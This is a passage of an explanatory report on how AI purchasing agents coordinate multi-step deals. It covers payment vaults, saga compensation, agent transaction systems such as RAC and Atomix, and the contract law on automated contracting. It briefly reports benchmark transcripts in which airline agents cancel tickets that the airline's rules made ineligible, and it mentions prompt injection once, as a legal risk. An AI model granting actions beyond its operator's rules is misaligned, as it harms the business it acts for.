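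*A402* reports a peak of 2,875 requests per second on one large server. The average request took 341 to 370 milliseconds as the total number of requests rose from 100 to 10,000. This included a 200-millisecond pause that stood in for the seller's work, and the network delays were also simulated, so the test measured the protocol's overhead, not the speed of a real service in trusted hardware. Running the vault on several machines made it more robust but slower. Two small copies handled 781 requests per second and ten handled 530.

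At the prices *A402* assumes, opening and closing a channel on Ethereum costs $3.35, while 100 separate x402 payments cost $95.02. However, most x402 payments run on Base and Solana, where the paper did not measure fees. Batch settlement, which x402 introduced two months after *A402* appeared, also replaces many ledger payments with a few. A402's main remaining advantage is its stronger link between payment and delivery.

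#### How far the hardware can support the claim

*A402* claims atomicity across execution, payment and delivery. The adaptor signature guarantees only that a seller who collects the money reveals the secret, so the claim also depends on the trusted hardware to guarantee that the secret unlocks a genuine report.

Suppose the data company found a flaw that let it extract the signing key from its own hardware. It could encrypt random text, send a valid incomplete signature and collect the payment. The vault would obtain the secret as promised, but would decrypt only the random text. The agent would have paid for work that nobody did, even though all the signatures were correct.

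The paper assumes that even someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot read the protected memory or change the approved code. Its analysis excludes hardware weaknesses, including side channels, which leak secrets through clues such as timing. This is a strong assumption here, because the seller may have the machine in its own building and would profit from breaking its protections. Doing so for a single one-cent report would hardly be worth the effort, but one extracted key might serve for many sales.

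The report could be inaccurate even if the hardware is sound, because the approved program might copy figures from an outdated database. The buyer also has to know which program to approve, and the seller has to run its whole service inside the protected area.

Like an escrow job, each exchange also covers only one seller. If the agent needs a credit report from one company and a freight quote from another before it can order, and the second company fails to produce the quote, the agent has still paid for the report.

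## Undoing completed steps by compensation

If the manufacturer's agent has already bought the parts when the haulier drops out, it can try to cancel the order. If it succeeds, the supplier puts the 90 units back on sale and refunds the 900. This is called compensation, and unlike a rollback, it does not restore the earlier state. Both companies' books still show an order and a cancellation, and the manufacturer may have lost some money to a cancellation fee.

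### Sagas

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem gave this approach its standard form in 1987. Long database transactions kept records locked while other work waited, so they proposed splitting such a transaction into a saga, a series of steps, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, that each take effect immediately. Each step has a matching compensation, *C*₁ to *C*ₙ. The saga runs the steps in order. If the third step fails, it runs *C*₂ and then *C*₁ to compensate for the two completed steps.

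Compensations run in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Suppose the agent orders the parts and then books a lorry to collect them under that order number. If it cancelled the parts first and then crashed, the lorry would arrive to collect an order that no longer existed.

A saga avoids the blocking that two-phase commit can cause, but it loses isolation, the property that nobody outside a transaction can see or use its unfinished results. The supplier may turn away another customer because the manufacturer has bought its last 90 units, and then receive a cancellation an hour later. Before that cancellation, the manufacturer's sales agent may see 90 parts on order and promise a customer machines made from them.

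Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, describes a travel agent that reads that a trip is on 14 June. While the agent spends several seconds drafting a reservation, the user moves the trip to 21 June. The agent books a flight for the old date, although no part of the software has failed. In a related problem, one agent acts on a plan that another agent later withdraws. Khan's software tracks who relied on what, and when a plan is withdrawn, it also cancels the work that depended on it. In live tests it prevented the error in all 120 sessions in which a supervising agent withdrew a plan.

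This works within one system that can track what all the agents do. The manufacturer cannot track what the supplier did after receiving its order. Khan also points out that cancelling dependent work assumes its effects can be undone, which is false for an email or payment that has already gone out.

#### An earlier standard for companies

In 2007 the standards body OASIS approved WS-BusinessActivity, which was meant to let different companies' web services take part in one saga. Under it, the supplier's service does its work, reports "completed" and stays ready to compensate. Once the coordinator has received the outcomes of the other steps, it sends either "close", which makes the result permanent, or "compensate". The supplier's service replies "compensated" if it has undone its part and "fail" if it could not.

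The standard gave companies a common way to request a compensation and to report that one had failed. Each company still decided what compensating meant, and the standard could not make a supplier take goods back.

### Choosing the order of the steps

An agent can reduce its cancellation fees by choosing which step to take first. Suppose the supplier has the goods with probability 0.9 and charges 90 to cancel an order, while a lorry is available with probability 0.8 and costs 15 to cancel. If the two chances are independent, there are four possible situations:

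| What is available | Probability | Fee if the agent orders goods first | Fee if it books carriage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods and carriage | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Goods only | 0.18 | 90 | 0 |
| Carriage only | 0.08 | 0 | 15 |
| Neither | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Ordering the goods first costs 0.18 × 90 = 16.2 in expected fees, while booking the carriage first costs 0.08 × 15 = 1.2. The deal succeeds 72% of the time either way. Carriage should also come first if the chances are not independent, for example because a storm could stop both companies. With these probabilities, expected fees are always at least 9 with goods first and at most 1.5 with carriage first.

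In a longer saga whose steps succeed or fail independently, let *p* be the probability that a step succeeds and *c* the cost of cancelling it. The cheapest order runs the steps from the lowest value of *cp*/(1 − *p*) to the highest. The value is 60 for the carriage and 810 for the goods, so the carriage comes first. Steps that are cheap to cancel or likely to fail therefore come early.

Cancellation fees also limit how often the agent can retry. Cancelling one goods order would reduce its budget from 1,000 to 910, too little for the original plan, which costs 960. Cancelling one lorry would leave 985, enough for another attempt.

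Carrying on is sometimes better than cancelling. If the agent has bought the goods and the lorry booking falls through, a replacement lorry at 80 would cost 20 more than planned but complete the deal. Cancelling the goods would cost 90 and leave the manufacturer with nothing.

#### Irreversible steps go last

If nobody can undo a step, cancelling it effectively means losing everything it put at stake. The agent should therefore leave such steps until all the others have succeeded. For example, it should email its customer a delivery date only after both the supplier and the haulier have confirmed.

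This rule protects only one irreversible step, because two cannot both be last. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), a system that manages the actions of AI agents, releases irreversible steps one after another. If the first succeeds and the second keeps failing, the software can only stop and report what has already happened. To prevent this, both outside services would have to offer a commit protocol or holds that expire, and ordinary email servers and web services offer neither.

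### When the agent does not know what happened

Compensation is only possible if the agent knows which steps took effect. If its order for 90 units gets no reply, the order may be lost or still on its way, or the reply may be lost. If the agent assumes the order failed and cancels the lorry, 90 units may be waiting at the supplier with no transport. If it assumes the order succeeded and sends the lorry, there may be nothing to collect.

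The usual remedy combines several precautions:

1. **Log before acting.** The agent writes the order to disk as "pending" before sending it. If the agent crashes, it can find the entry when it restarts. Otherwise it would not know that there was an order to ask about.
2. **Use an idempotency key.** The agent includes the same unique order number, the key, in every retry so that the supplier recognizes repeats.
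3. **Ask for the status.** If the supplier finds the order, the question is settled. If it does not, the order may still be in transit.
4. **Cancel by key.** An agent that no longer wants the goods can ask the supplier to cancel the key itself. The supplier then rejects the order if it arrives later. This works only if the supplier's software accepts cancellations for orders it has never seen.
5. **Reconcile.** The manufacturer regularly compares its log with the supplier's order list and its own bank statement, and a person investigates any differences.

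To test the first two precautions, Mohammadi and colleagues stopped their software at four points around an action, 50 times at each. No action happened twice, and none was lost once it had run. In the 100 trials where they stopped the software before the action, the action never took place. However, a local database checked the keys, so the test does not show what another company's system would do.

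The key is useful only if it reaches the counterparty. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system that attaches a key to every action it releases, but its connection to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to software, does not pass the key on. If the receiving service crashes partway through a call, it may get the same call again without a key to identify it as a repeat.

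### Software that undoes an agent's steps

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapted sagas to teams of AI agents. In its main example, agents book flights, hotels and trains, and each booking has a matching cancellation "with applicable fees" or under the seller's policy. But the experiments were planning puzzles. In one, a flight lands three hours late and disrupts a family's dinner plans. Without SagaLLM, Claude 3.7 produced a new plan that left the oven unattended and allowed 30 minutes for an hour's drive. SagaLLM kept the constraints outside the conversation and returned everyone to their last saved position before replanning. The system was only changing a schedule, so no airline or hotel had to agree to anything.

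SagaLLM leaves much of the compensation to the language model. According to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026), the model writes the code that runs the plan, chooses the action that reverses each step and works out that action's inputs. If the model copied the wrong booking number, it could cancel somebody else's room.

#### Robust Agent Compensation

RAC moves the control of undoing into fixed code. It can be added to an existing agent and works as follows:

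1. The code logs each tool call before running it, and then logs the result.
2. If a call fails and the problem looks temporary, the code tries again.
3. If that does not work, it asks a language model for an alternative tool.
4. If the alternative fails too, the code sorts all completed calls so that dependent steps come first, and runs the compensation for each.
5. It tells the agent what failed and what it has undone, so that the agent can decide what to do next.

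A developer can specify in advance that "cancel flight" reverses "book flight", or the tool's maker can do so in the tool's description. Otherwise RAC uses a language model to choose the reversing action, as it did in most of the experiments. The fixed code controls when to undo steps and in what order, but the model may still choose the action that undoes each step.

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and a plain agent on customer-service tasks, with all three running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The plain agent succeeded in 82% of airline tasks, 90% of retail tasks and 45% of telecom tasks. RAC reached 97%, 100% and 99%, and SagaLLM did about as well. An agent also counted as succeeding if it left everything unchanged and passed the customer to a person.

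Three further tests included failures that the instructions did not mention. Each system had three attempts:

| Test | Plain agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine fails temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A machine fails permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails, so the agent must cancel the first two | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

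The third test is closest to the manufacturer's problem, but its result is weak evidence because there were only three attempts. When Perera and colleagues repeated them with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system, including RAC, failed all three. The comparison with SagaLLM is also uncertain, because they had to repair SagaLLM's published code before it would run.

RAC has two weaknesses that matter for trade between companies. First, if it finds no compensation for an action, it treats the action as having no side effects. This is convenient for a command that prints text, but RAC would treat an irreversible payment the same way. Second, in the published pseudocode, a failed compensation ends the rollback with an error report, so if the haulier refused to cancel, RAC would not go on to cancel the parts.

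#### Atomix

Atomix requires developers to describe each tool in advance, in about 17 lines of code on average. The description states what the tool affects, how to recognize repeated calls and how to undo them. It also puts every action into a class:

- **Reversible actions**, including purchases with a cancellation fee, run immediately. If the larger operation fails, fixed code runs their compensations in reverse order.
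- **Bufferable actions**, such as changes to local files, wait until the whole operation succeeds.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as emails and money transfers, also wait until then.

In Mohammadi and colleagues' example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car at once, while Atomix holds back the confirmation email. If the flight reservation fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

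Atomix also makes an operation wait for earlier work on the same resource to finish, and restarts it if the information it relied on has changed. This restores some of the isolation that a saga gives up, but only among agents that use Atomix. When four agents made conflicting changes to the same orders, about five conflicts per run got through without protection, and none did with Atomix in 100 runs.

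To test recovery, Mohammadi and colleagues gave each tool call a 10% or 30% chance of a fault while GPT-4.1 handled retail customer-service tasks. Faults could occur before a call took effect, after it took effect but before the reply, or during a compensation. Calls could also arrive twice or time out. A task counted as a clean success only if it left no duplicates or unfinished compensations. In a separate test, they counted how many of 500 emails were sent even though the operation they belonged to had failed.

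| Method | Clean success, 10% faults | Clean success, 30% faults | Wrongly sent emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% | 0 |
| Restoring a saved state and replaying | 63% | 53% | 200 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 40% | 3% | 0 |
| Ordinary saga | 37% | 7% | 400 |
| No protection | 27% | 0% | 500 |

The results are clearest for email. An ordinary saga sends the email first and then cannot take it back. Try-confirm-cancel also sent no wrong emails, but only because the researchers had written special handling for the email tool.

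The recovery results are less certain. Each figure comes from only 30 tasks, so the difference between Atomix and replaying a saved state could easily be due to chance. The researchers also wrote their own versions of the competing methods. When faults came in bursts of three, as they might during a real outage, Atomix succeeded in 67% of tasks, compared with 60% for an agent with no protection.

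Atomix depends on developers describing each action correctly. When the researchers deliberately put actions in the wrong class, 17 irreversible actions leaked out in 200 trials. In another test, they made compensations fail 30% of the time. Of 600 operations, 557 still ended cleanly, and Atomix correctly flagged the other 43 for a person, who would then have to resolve them with the counterparty.

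#### Mnemosyne and Janus

*Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) lets a language model propose repairs, but fixed code decides whether to accept them. The code rejects a compensation if later steps still depend on what it would undo. For example, it would refuse to refund a reservation after goods that depended on it had shipped. In one test, four language models proposed 40 responses to disruptions partway through a job. The code accepted 24, rejected 16 and let no invalid change through. It also handled 12 cases in which a new failure interrupted a repair.

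The code can enforce only the rules someone has given it. Chang and Geng also did not test failed outside actions or timeouts, the cases where a counterparty matters most.

Janus handles compensation with fixed code, using actions developers registered in advance. It writes a signed record of each decision before releasing the action. Arslan stopped the software 225 times at different points, and each saga resumed and reached the same result as an uninterrupted run. If a compensation fails, Janus sets the saga aside.

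In one experiment, Janus paid out five loans, failed to send the borrowers a notice, and then recorded five successful refunds. The borrowers were simulated. A real lender would need its borrowers to return the money, and some might already have spent it.

### Tests without a difficult counterparty

Another company might refuse a cancellation, charge for it, or have already spent money on the deal. Tests of these systems cover hardly any of these cases.

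**Refusal.** Atomix and Janus come closest to testing refusal, because they make some compensations fail. But the failures are technical faults, and no counterparty decides whether to cooperate or negotiates the terms.

The airline in a popular family of customer-service tests is even more accommodating. Its rules, reproduced in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), let a customer cancel an economy ticket within 24 hours of booking, if the airline has cancelled the flight, or if insurance covers the reason. The booking software does not check these conditions, so the airline's AI agent must.

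The cancellation therefore goes through even when the agent makes a mistake. In a transcript from *MemComposer* (2026), an agent cancels a booking for a reason the insurance does not cover, and the customer gets the full $104 back. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) records another ineligible cancellation, of an uninsured economy ticket more than 24 hours old. A manufacturer's agent trained or tested only against software that allows these cancellations might act as if every supplier will agree to cancel.

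**Charges.** *OutfitterBench* (2026), a test in which an AI agent manages rentals, does put a price on withdrawal. If the merchant drops a confirmed order, it owes the customer a share of the first day's price:

share = 1 − 0.75 × min(*N*/7, 1)

Here *N* is the number of days' notice. The merchant owes 25% with a week's notice, about 68% with three days' notice and 100% on the same day, so an agent that delays a necessary cancellation has to pay more. But the formula is fixed, and the customer cannot refuse the payment or claim a larger loss.

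Charges matter because a system may run more compensations than it needs. In the test with three flight bookings, RAC carried out an average of 15 compensations, although two cancellations would have been enough. At the haulier's fee of 15 per compensation, those 15 would cost 225. In another test, SagaLLM performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensations when its running time was not limited. A measure that considers only the final state does not count this waste.

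None of these tests includes a supplier that has relied on the order by buying steel for it or turning away another customer. Mnemosyne checks for dependent steps, but only those in its own records.

### A cancellation is a request or a right

A tool called "cancel flight" only sends the airline a request, and it works because the airline has agreed to act on such requests. When the manufacturer's agent asks to cancel 90 parts, the supplier can accept, demand a fee, refuse or not reply. The request can also time out, so it needs its own log entry and idempotency key.

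If the contract gives the manufacturer the right to cancel for a fee of 90, the agent knows what failure will cost and can use that figure to choose the order of its steps. Without that right, the agent has to negotiate after losing most of its bargaining power. Suppose the manufacturer has no transport and could resell the parts for only 500. It would gain by paying the supplier any fee below 400 to take them back, so a supplier that knew this could ask for almost 400.

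The agent should therefore settle the cancellation terms before the first step, including the deadline, the fee, how to give notice and when the refund will arrive. The refund date is easy to overlook. The simulated airline returns money in five to seven business days. If the supplier took as long, the manufacturer would have only 100 of its 1,000 available and could not order the parts elsewhere until the 810 refund arrived.

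## What contract law enforces and what it unwinds

A right to cancel helps the manufacturer only if the agents' messages form a contract that binds both companies. Contract law determines when they do, and what each company owes the other if the deal later fails.

Two sets of rules cover most sales of this kind. Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute that nearly every US state has enacted, governs sales of goods within the United States. The UN sales convention of 1980 governs many sales between companies in different countries, normally when both countries have joined and the companies have not opted out. As of September 2026, China, Germany and Japan had joined, but India, Indonesia and South Africa had not (UNCITRAL, 2026). Neither set of rules covers the haulier's contract, because carriage is a service.

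### When an acceptance takes effect

A contract normally needs an offer and an acceptance. If the supplier's website lists 90 units at 10, the listing is usually only an invitation to make offers. The manufacturer's order is then the offer, and the supplier accepts by confirming it. If the listing were itself an offer, three agents that ordered the same 90 units would each have a contract. UNCITRAL (2026) keeps this rule in a draft that combines its earlier texts on electronic commerce, with an exception for sellers who clearly show that they intend to be bound.

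Under the UN sales convention, an acceptance takes effect when it reaches the party that made the offer. Silence alone is not acceptance, and a reply that changes the price, quantity or delivery date is a new offer.

The law avoids the two generals problem by fixing a moment when the contract forms, whether or not both companies know it has. One company therefore bears the risk of not knowing. If the manufacturer's acceptance gets lost, there is no contract under the convention, although the manufacturer's agent may believe there is. Under the traditional common-law rule for letters, an acceptance takes effect when the sender posts it, so the supplier would have a contract it didn't know about. Courts have not settled whether that rule applies to messages between computers.

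Under the 2005 UN convention on electronic communications, a message counts as received once the recipient can retrieve it at the address they designated, even if they never do. A supplier whose agent is offline can therefore enter a contract without noticing.

The sales convention also has a rule for messages that cross. Hood's draft for trade between agents left this problem to the order of entries in a log. Under the convention, a supplier can revoke an offer only if the revocation arrives before the manufacturer has sent its acceptance. Suppose the supplier sends a revocation at 10:00:00 and the manufacturer sends its acceptance at 10:00:02. The revocation arrives at 10:00:04, which is too late, and the companies have a contract from 10:00:05, when the acceptance arrives.

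An acceptance that arrives after the offer has expired normally has no effect. But if a written acceptance shows that it would have arrived in time if not for an unusual delay, it still counts unless the supplier promptly objects. A supplier's agent that discards late messages without replying could therefore commit its principal to a sale.

#### Firm offers as holds

The manufacturer may want the supplier's offer to stay open while it looks for a lorry. Under the common law, a company can generally revoke an offer before acceptance, even if it promised to keep the offer open, unless the other side paid for that promise. The UCC makes an exception for merchants. If the supplier promises in a signed record to keep its offer open, it cannot revoke the offer during the stated time, up to three months. Under the UN sales convention, an offer is irrevocable if it indicates that it is, for example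 by stating a fixed time for acceptance.

A firm offer works like a hold, but it binds the supplier to its promise without locking the goods. The supplier can still sell the 90 units to someone else on Thursday. If the manufacturer then accepts on Friday, it has a contract and can claim damages, but it doesn't get the parts.

The exception for merchants does not cover the haulier's offer of a lorry. Where the common law governs that offer, the manufacturer may need to pay a small fee to keep it open. Pardon and Pautasso suggested charging such a fee for a longer hold, and here the fee also makes the hold enforceable.

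### Contracts that no person has read

Two AI agents can make a deal without any person reading the offer or the acceptance. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has enacted, two companies' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if nobody was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. Ordinary contract law then determines what those terms are.

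Section 10 deals with errors in transmission, and its main rules protect two groups:

- **Companies that use an agreed check.** Suppose an order for 90 units arrives as 900, and the companies had agreed to confirm a hash of every order. If the manufacturer followed the procedure and the supplier skipped it, the manufacturer can escape the larger order, provided the check would have revealed the error.
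- **People who make a mistake while dealing with a machine.** Someone who types 900 instead of 90 can escape the order if the machine gave no chance to correct it. The person must promptly report the error, take reasonable steps to return anything received and not have benefited from it.

The second rule does not protect a company whose software made the mistake. For other errors, section 10 refers the parties to their contract and to general law, including the law of mistake.

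#### The UN model law

UNCITRAL adopted a more recent text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in 2024. Model laws have no legal force until a country enacts them. Article 5 gives contracts made by automated systems the same recognition as section 14 of the US act. Article 7 attributes a system's action to a person in three steps:

1. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, it applies.
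2. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose.
3. An unexpected result is not, on its own, a reason to deny attribution.

In its guide for legislators, UNCITRAL explains that automated systems are tools with no will or legal personality. To identify the user, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The user may be acting for someone else. For example, if a purchasing service runs the system for a manufacturer, the law of agency determines whether the service could bind the manufacturer.

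The manufacturer's private instructions therefore give it little protection. If its agent has a budget of 1,000 but orders 120 units for 1,200, the order is still the manufacturer's, and the supplier has no reason to doubt it. A better safeguard is to agree with the supplier in advance that orders above 1,000 need confirmation from a named person.

Article 8, which countries can leave out, offers a narrow escape from unexpected actions. The other party cannot rely on an action if two conditions hold:

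- The company that used the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it.

If the manufacturer has ordered about 90 units every month and its agent then orders 9,000 units for 90,000, both conditions probably hold. For the order of 120 units, the second condition fails, and the first may fail too if the agent has made the same mistake before and the manufacturer has not corrected it.

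Article 8 covers programming errors, interference by outsiders, and the unpredictability of AI. It would therefore probably cover a prompt injection attack, but only if the supplier should have noticed that something was wrong. The parties can agree to allocate the risk differently.

#### Who has enacted it

UNCITRAL's September 2026 status table has no column for this model law, so it doesn't show whether any jurisdiction has enacted it. UNCITRAL says its 1996 model law on electronic commerce has influenced legislation in 88 countries.

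The Parliament of Mauritius came close in May 2026 with the Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026, which recognizes contracts between automated systems and lets people withdraw typing errors in some cases. But the act has no equivalent of article 7 or article 8, and the government had yet to announce when it would take effect.

Other countries may follow. The Commonwealth published a model law on digital trade in 2025 to help its members adopt the newer UN texts, as Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* explains. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the European Commission was considering either integrating the UN model law into EU law or relying on softer measures such as voluntary contract terms. An expert group that began work in July 2026 will help the Commission develop such terms, according to the Commission's *Innovative technologies and data in contracts*.

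### Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal examined an expensive mistake made by trading software. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it. B2C2 traded there with its own software.

On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed its own orders, so the program could no longer read prices from other exchanges. Quoine had made about 98% of the trades by market-makers, the traders who keep offers to buy and sell available, so few ordinary orders remained.

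Maxime Boonen, who designed B2C2's software, had given it a default price of 10 bitcoins for one ether so that it would still have a price to work with when the market was almost empty. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoins.

On 19 April, Quoine's exchange calculated that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was now B2C2's. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309.2518 ether for 3,092.517116 bitcoins, about 250 times the market rate.

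The exchange settled the trades automatically, which left the customers' bitcoin balances negative. When Quoine noticed the next day, it cancelled the trades and reversed the entries in everyone's accounts, which led B2C2 to sue.

Quoine's terms of use called a filled order "irreversible". Quoine relied on a risk statement on its website, which warned that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The court held that no term of the contract, express or implied, gave Quoine the right to cancel. Quoine had therefore broken its contract with B2C2. (B2C2 also claimed that Quoine had held the bitcoins in trust for it, but lost on that point. The courts had left the amount of damages for a later stage.)

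#### Whose knowledge counts

Quoine also argued that the sales were invalid because its customers had made a mistake. In English and Singapore law, one party's mistake does not normally invalidate a contract unless the other party knew of it or, in some cases, should have known. But no person at B2C2 knew of the trades when the software made them.

Four of the five judges looked to what the programmer, Boonen, knew (Fountain Court, *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal*, 2020; WongPartnership, *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*). They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept such an offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that. They considered his knowledge from the time he wrote the program until the software made the contracts. A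 programmer who notices an error and leaves the software running to exploit it could therefore lose the profit. The majority found that Boonen had not contemplated such a mistake, so the sales stood.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. According to *Algorithmic contracts*, he thought the usual rules on mistake did not fit trades without human involvement. He would have let a court set a contract aside, no matter when the mistake occurred, if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would find it obvious that something had gone fundamentally wrong.

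Suppose the supplier's software offers the 90 units at 0.10 each by mistake, and the manufacturer's agent buys them at once for 9. Under the majority's test, the supplier would have to show what the programmer of the manufacturer's agent knew or should have known. Under Mance's test, the price itself would be strong evidence. Article 8 of the UN model law is closer to Mance's test, because showing that the buyer should have known is enough.

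The majority's test is also harder to apply to current AI agents. B2C2's software was deterministic, always giving the same response to the same input, and the court treated this as important. The person who writes instructions for a language model cannot know its offers in advance in the same way. UNCITRAL considered a general rule on a company's state of mind, based on how it designed and used its system, but left the question to judges.

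Quoine might have avoided the dispute if the contract its users accepted had clearly given it the right to reverse abnormal trades. UNCITRAL's guide notes that article 8 leaves such platform rules in force.

### Who has to perform first

Even with a contract, each company wants the other to perform first. If the contract does not set the order, then under the UCC the manufacturer does not have to pay until the supplier offers the goods as agreed, and the supplier does not have to hand them over until the manufacturer offers payment. The manufacturer can normally inspect the goods before it pays. The UN sales convention has similar rules.

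These rules determine who is in breach, but they cannot make the exchange simultaneous. A manufacturer that agrees to pay 900 in advance gives up the right to withhold payment until delivery.

A company may also lose confidence in its counterparty before performance is due. Suppose the manufacturer learns on Tuesday that the supplier has missed three deliveries to other customers. Under the UCC, if the manufacturer has reasonable grounds for doubt, it can make a written demand for adequate assurance, such as proof that the parts are in stock. It can suspend payment until it receives this assurance, if doing so is commercially reasonable. If the supplier does not provide adequate assurance within a reasonable time of at most 30 days, it has repudiated the contract and the manufacturer can buy elsewhere.

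If a counterparty stays silent, its silence has a legal effect whether it has failed or is only slow, so the other company does not have to find out which. A 30-day limit is too long for an agent that needs parts by Monday, so the companies could agree on a shorter one, such as 24 hours.

The UN sales convention sets a higher threshold for suspension. A company may suspend its performance only if it becomes apparent that the other company will not perform a substantial part of its obligations, for example because it has run out of money. The suspending company must immediately notify the other company, and must continue performing if it receives adequate assurance.

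### When the carriage fails

Suppose the haulier withdraws after both contracts are in force. The supplier has done nothing wrong, so the manufacturer must still take the 90 units and pay 900. Courts sometimes excuse a company when an extraordinary event defeats the purpose of a contract, but the loss of one lorry is an ordinary business risk.

The manufacturer can avoid this with a term that links the contracts. For example, the order could take effect only if a haulier confirms by noon on Friday that it will carry the parts on Monday. If no haulier confirms, neither company owes anything. The haulier's contract needs a similar term about the parts, or the manufacturer could pay 60 for an empty lorry.

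A linking term can also give the manufacturer a free option, like the one Alice has in a swap. If the market price of the parts falls to 8.50 by Friday, the manufacturer would save 135 by letting the order lapse and buying the same parts elsewhere, so it has a reason not to look very hard for a lorry. Courts can refuse to let a company rely on the failure of a condition if the company deliberately caused that failure, but the supplier would have to prove this. The term should therefore require the manufacturer to make a reasonable effort, and the agent should record which hauliers it contacted. The supplier may also ask for a fee.

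Another solution is to buy the parts delivered, under a single contract for 960. The supplier then has to find the lorry, and if it cannot, it is in breach. It may charge more for taking this risk.

Without either arrangement, the manufacturer can claim only from the haulier. If a replacement lorry costs 80 instead of 60, the manufacturer's basic loss is 20. If it turns down the replacement and sells the parts at a loss of 135, it will probably still recover only 20, because the law does not compensate losses that a company could reasonably have avoided.

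When no replacement is available, the result may depend on what the haulier knew. In *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft, which was needed as the pattern for a new one. The English court refused to award the mill's lost profits because the carrier had no reason to expect that the delay would keep the mill closed. The manufacturer's agent should therefore tell the haulier, before they agree, that the parts order depends on the lorry. The haulier may respond by limiting its liability, as many carriers do.

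### Restitution and damages

If a contract fails after one side has performed, a court may order restitution, damages or both. Restitution returns what each company handed over. Damages are usually meant to put the injured company in the position it would have reached if the other had performed.

Suppose the manufacturer wrongfully withdraws before it has paid or received anything. The supplier resells the 90 units to another customer at 8.50 and receives 765 instead of 900. Neither side has anything to give back, but the supplier can claim damages of 135. Under both the UCC and the UN sales convention, the supplier must resell in a reasonable way and can add costs such as extra storage to its claim. The UCC also deducts any expenses the supplier saved.

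If the manufacturer had already paid, the supplier would owe it a refund of 900 with interest under the UN sales convention after ending the contract because of the breach. The manufacturer would still owe damages of 135, so the net refund would be 765 before interest and costs.

| What happens | Restitution | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer withdraws before paying, and the supplier resells at 8.50 | None | 135 to the supplier |
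| The manufacturer withdraws after paying 900, and the supplier resells at 8.50 | 900 to the manufacturer | 135 to the supplier |
| The supplier keeps 900 and delivers nothing, and a replacement costs 11.50 per unit | 900 to the manufacturer | 135 to the manufacturer, possibly plus 60 for a wasted lorry |
| A court sets the sale aside for mistake after delivery and payment | 900 to the manufacturer, 90 units to the supplier | Usually none |

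In the third row, the manufacturer would eventually receive compensation, but its agent could not fix the problem within its budget. Even a prompt refund would raise the agent's balance from 40 to only 940, while the replacement parts cost 1,035. The principal would have to provide more money long before a court awarded any damages.

Damages also depend on the market. If the supplier resells at 11, it can keep the extra 90 it makes over the contract price, and the manufacturer owes nothing for withdrawing except perhaps some expenses. If instead the supplier has enough stock for every customer, it could have sold to both buyers, so the second sale does not replace the first. Under the UCC, it may then be able to claim its lost profit. If each unit costs the supplier 7, that profit is 3 × 90 = 270, twice the price difference.

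An agreed cancellation fee avoids these calculations. But if the fee is charged for a breach, US courts will not enforce it when it is unreasonably large compared with the expected or actual harm. If the loss were 135, a fee of 90 would be easy to defend, but a fee of 900 would not.

Restitution can itself raise the problem of fair exchange, for example if the supplier must refund 900 and the manufacturer must return 90 units. The UN sales convention requires them to do so at the same time, but again doesn't specify how to coordinate the exchange.

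### When someone else has bought the goods

The supplier may not be able to recover the parts if the manufacturer has resold them. Suppose the manufacturer obtained the 90 units with a payment that later failed, then sold them to a machine builder that paid in full and suspected nothing. Under the UCC, the machine builder normally keeps the parts, and the supplier can claim money from the manufacturer.

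This protects people who buy in good faith. The machine builder could not have inspected every earlier contract for the parts, and it would pay less for them if an unknown company might reclaim them. Also, the supplier chose to deal with the manufacturer. The UN sales convention leaves ownership to national law, so its rules on restitution apply only between the buyer and the seller.

Whether a wronged party can recover goods that have been resold depends on the kind of defect in the first sale. In common-law systems, some defects make a contract void, meaning it never had legal effect. The buyer, like a thief, then generally has no ownership to pass on. Other defects, such as most frauds, make the contract voidable, meaning it is valid until the wronged party sets it aside. If the buyer resells the goods before then to someone who pays in good faith, the wronged party can no longer recover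 them. An agent that discovers a fraud should therefore notify its principal immediately.

States that have enacted the 2022 UCC amendments extend similar protection to many digital assets. A person who pays for such an asset and obtains control of it in good faith, without notice of anyone else's claim, can keep it free of that claim.

### The European Law Institute's draft terms

Companies can put many of these rules in their own contracts without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers wording for this. The European Law Institute (ELI), which drafts model legal rules, is developing the terms with UNCITRAL. ELI's governing bodies have not approved this draft, dated 28 May 2026, and the project runs until March 2027 (European Law Institute, *ELI Model Contractual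 Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*).

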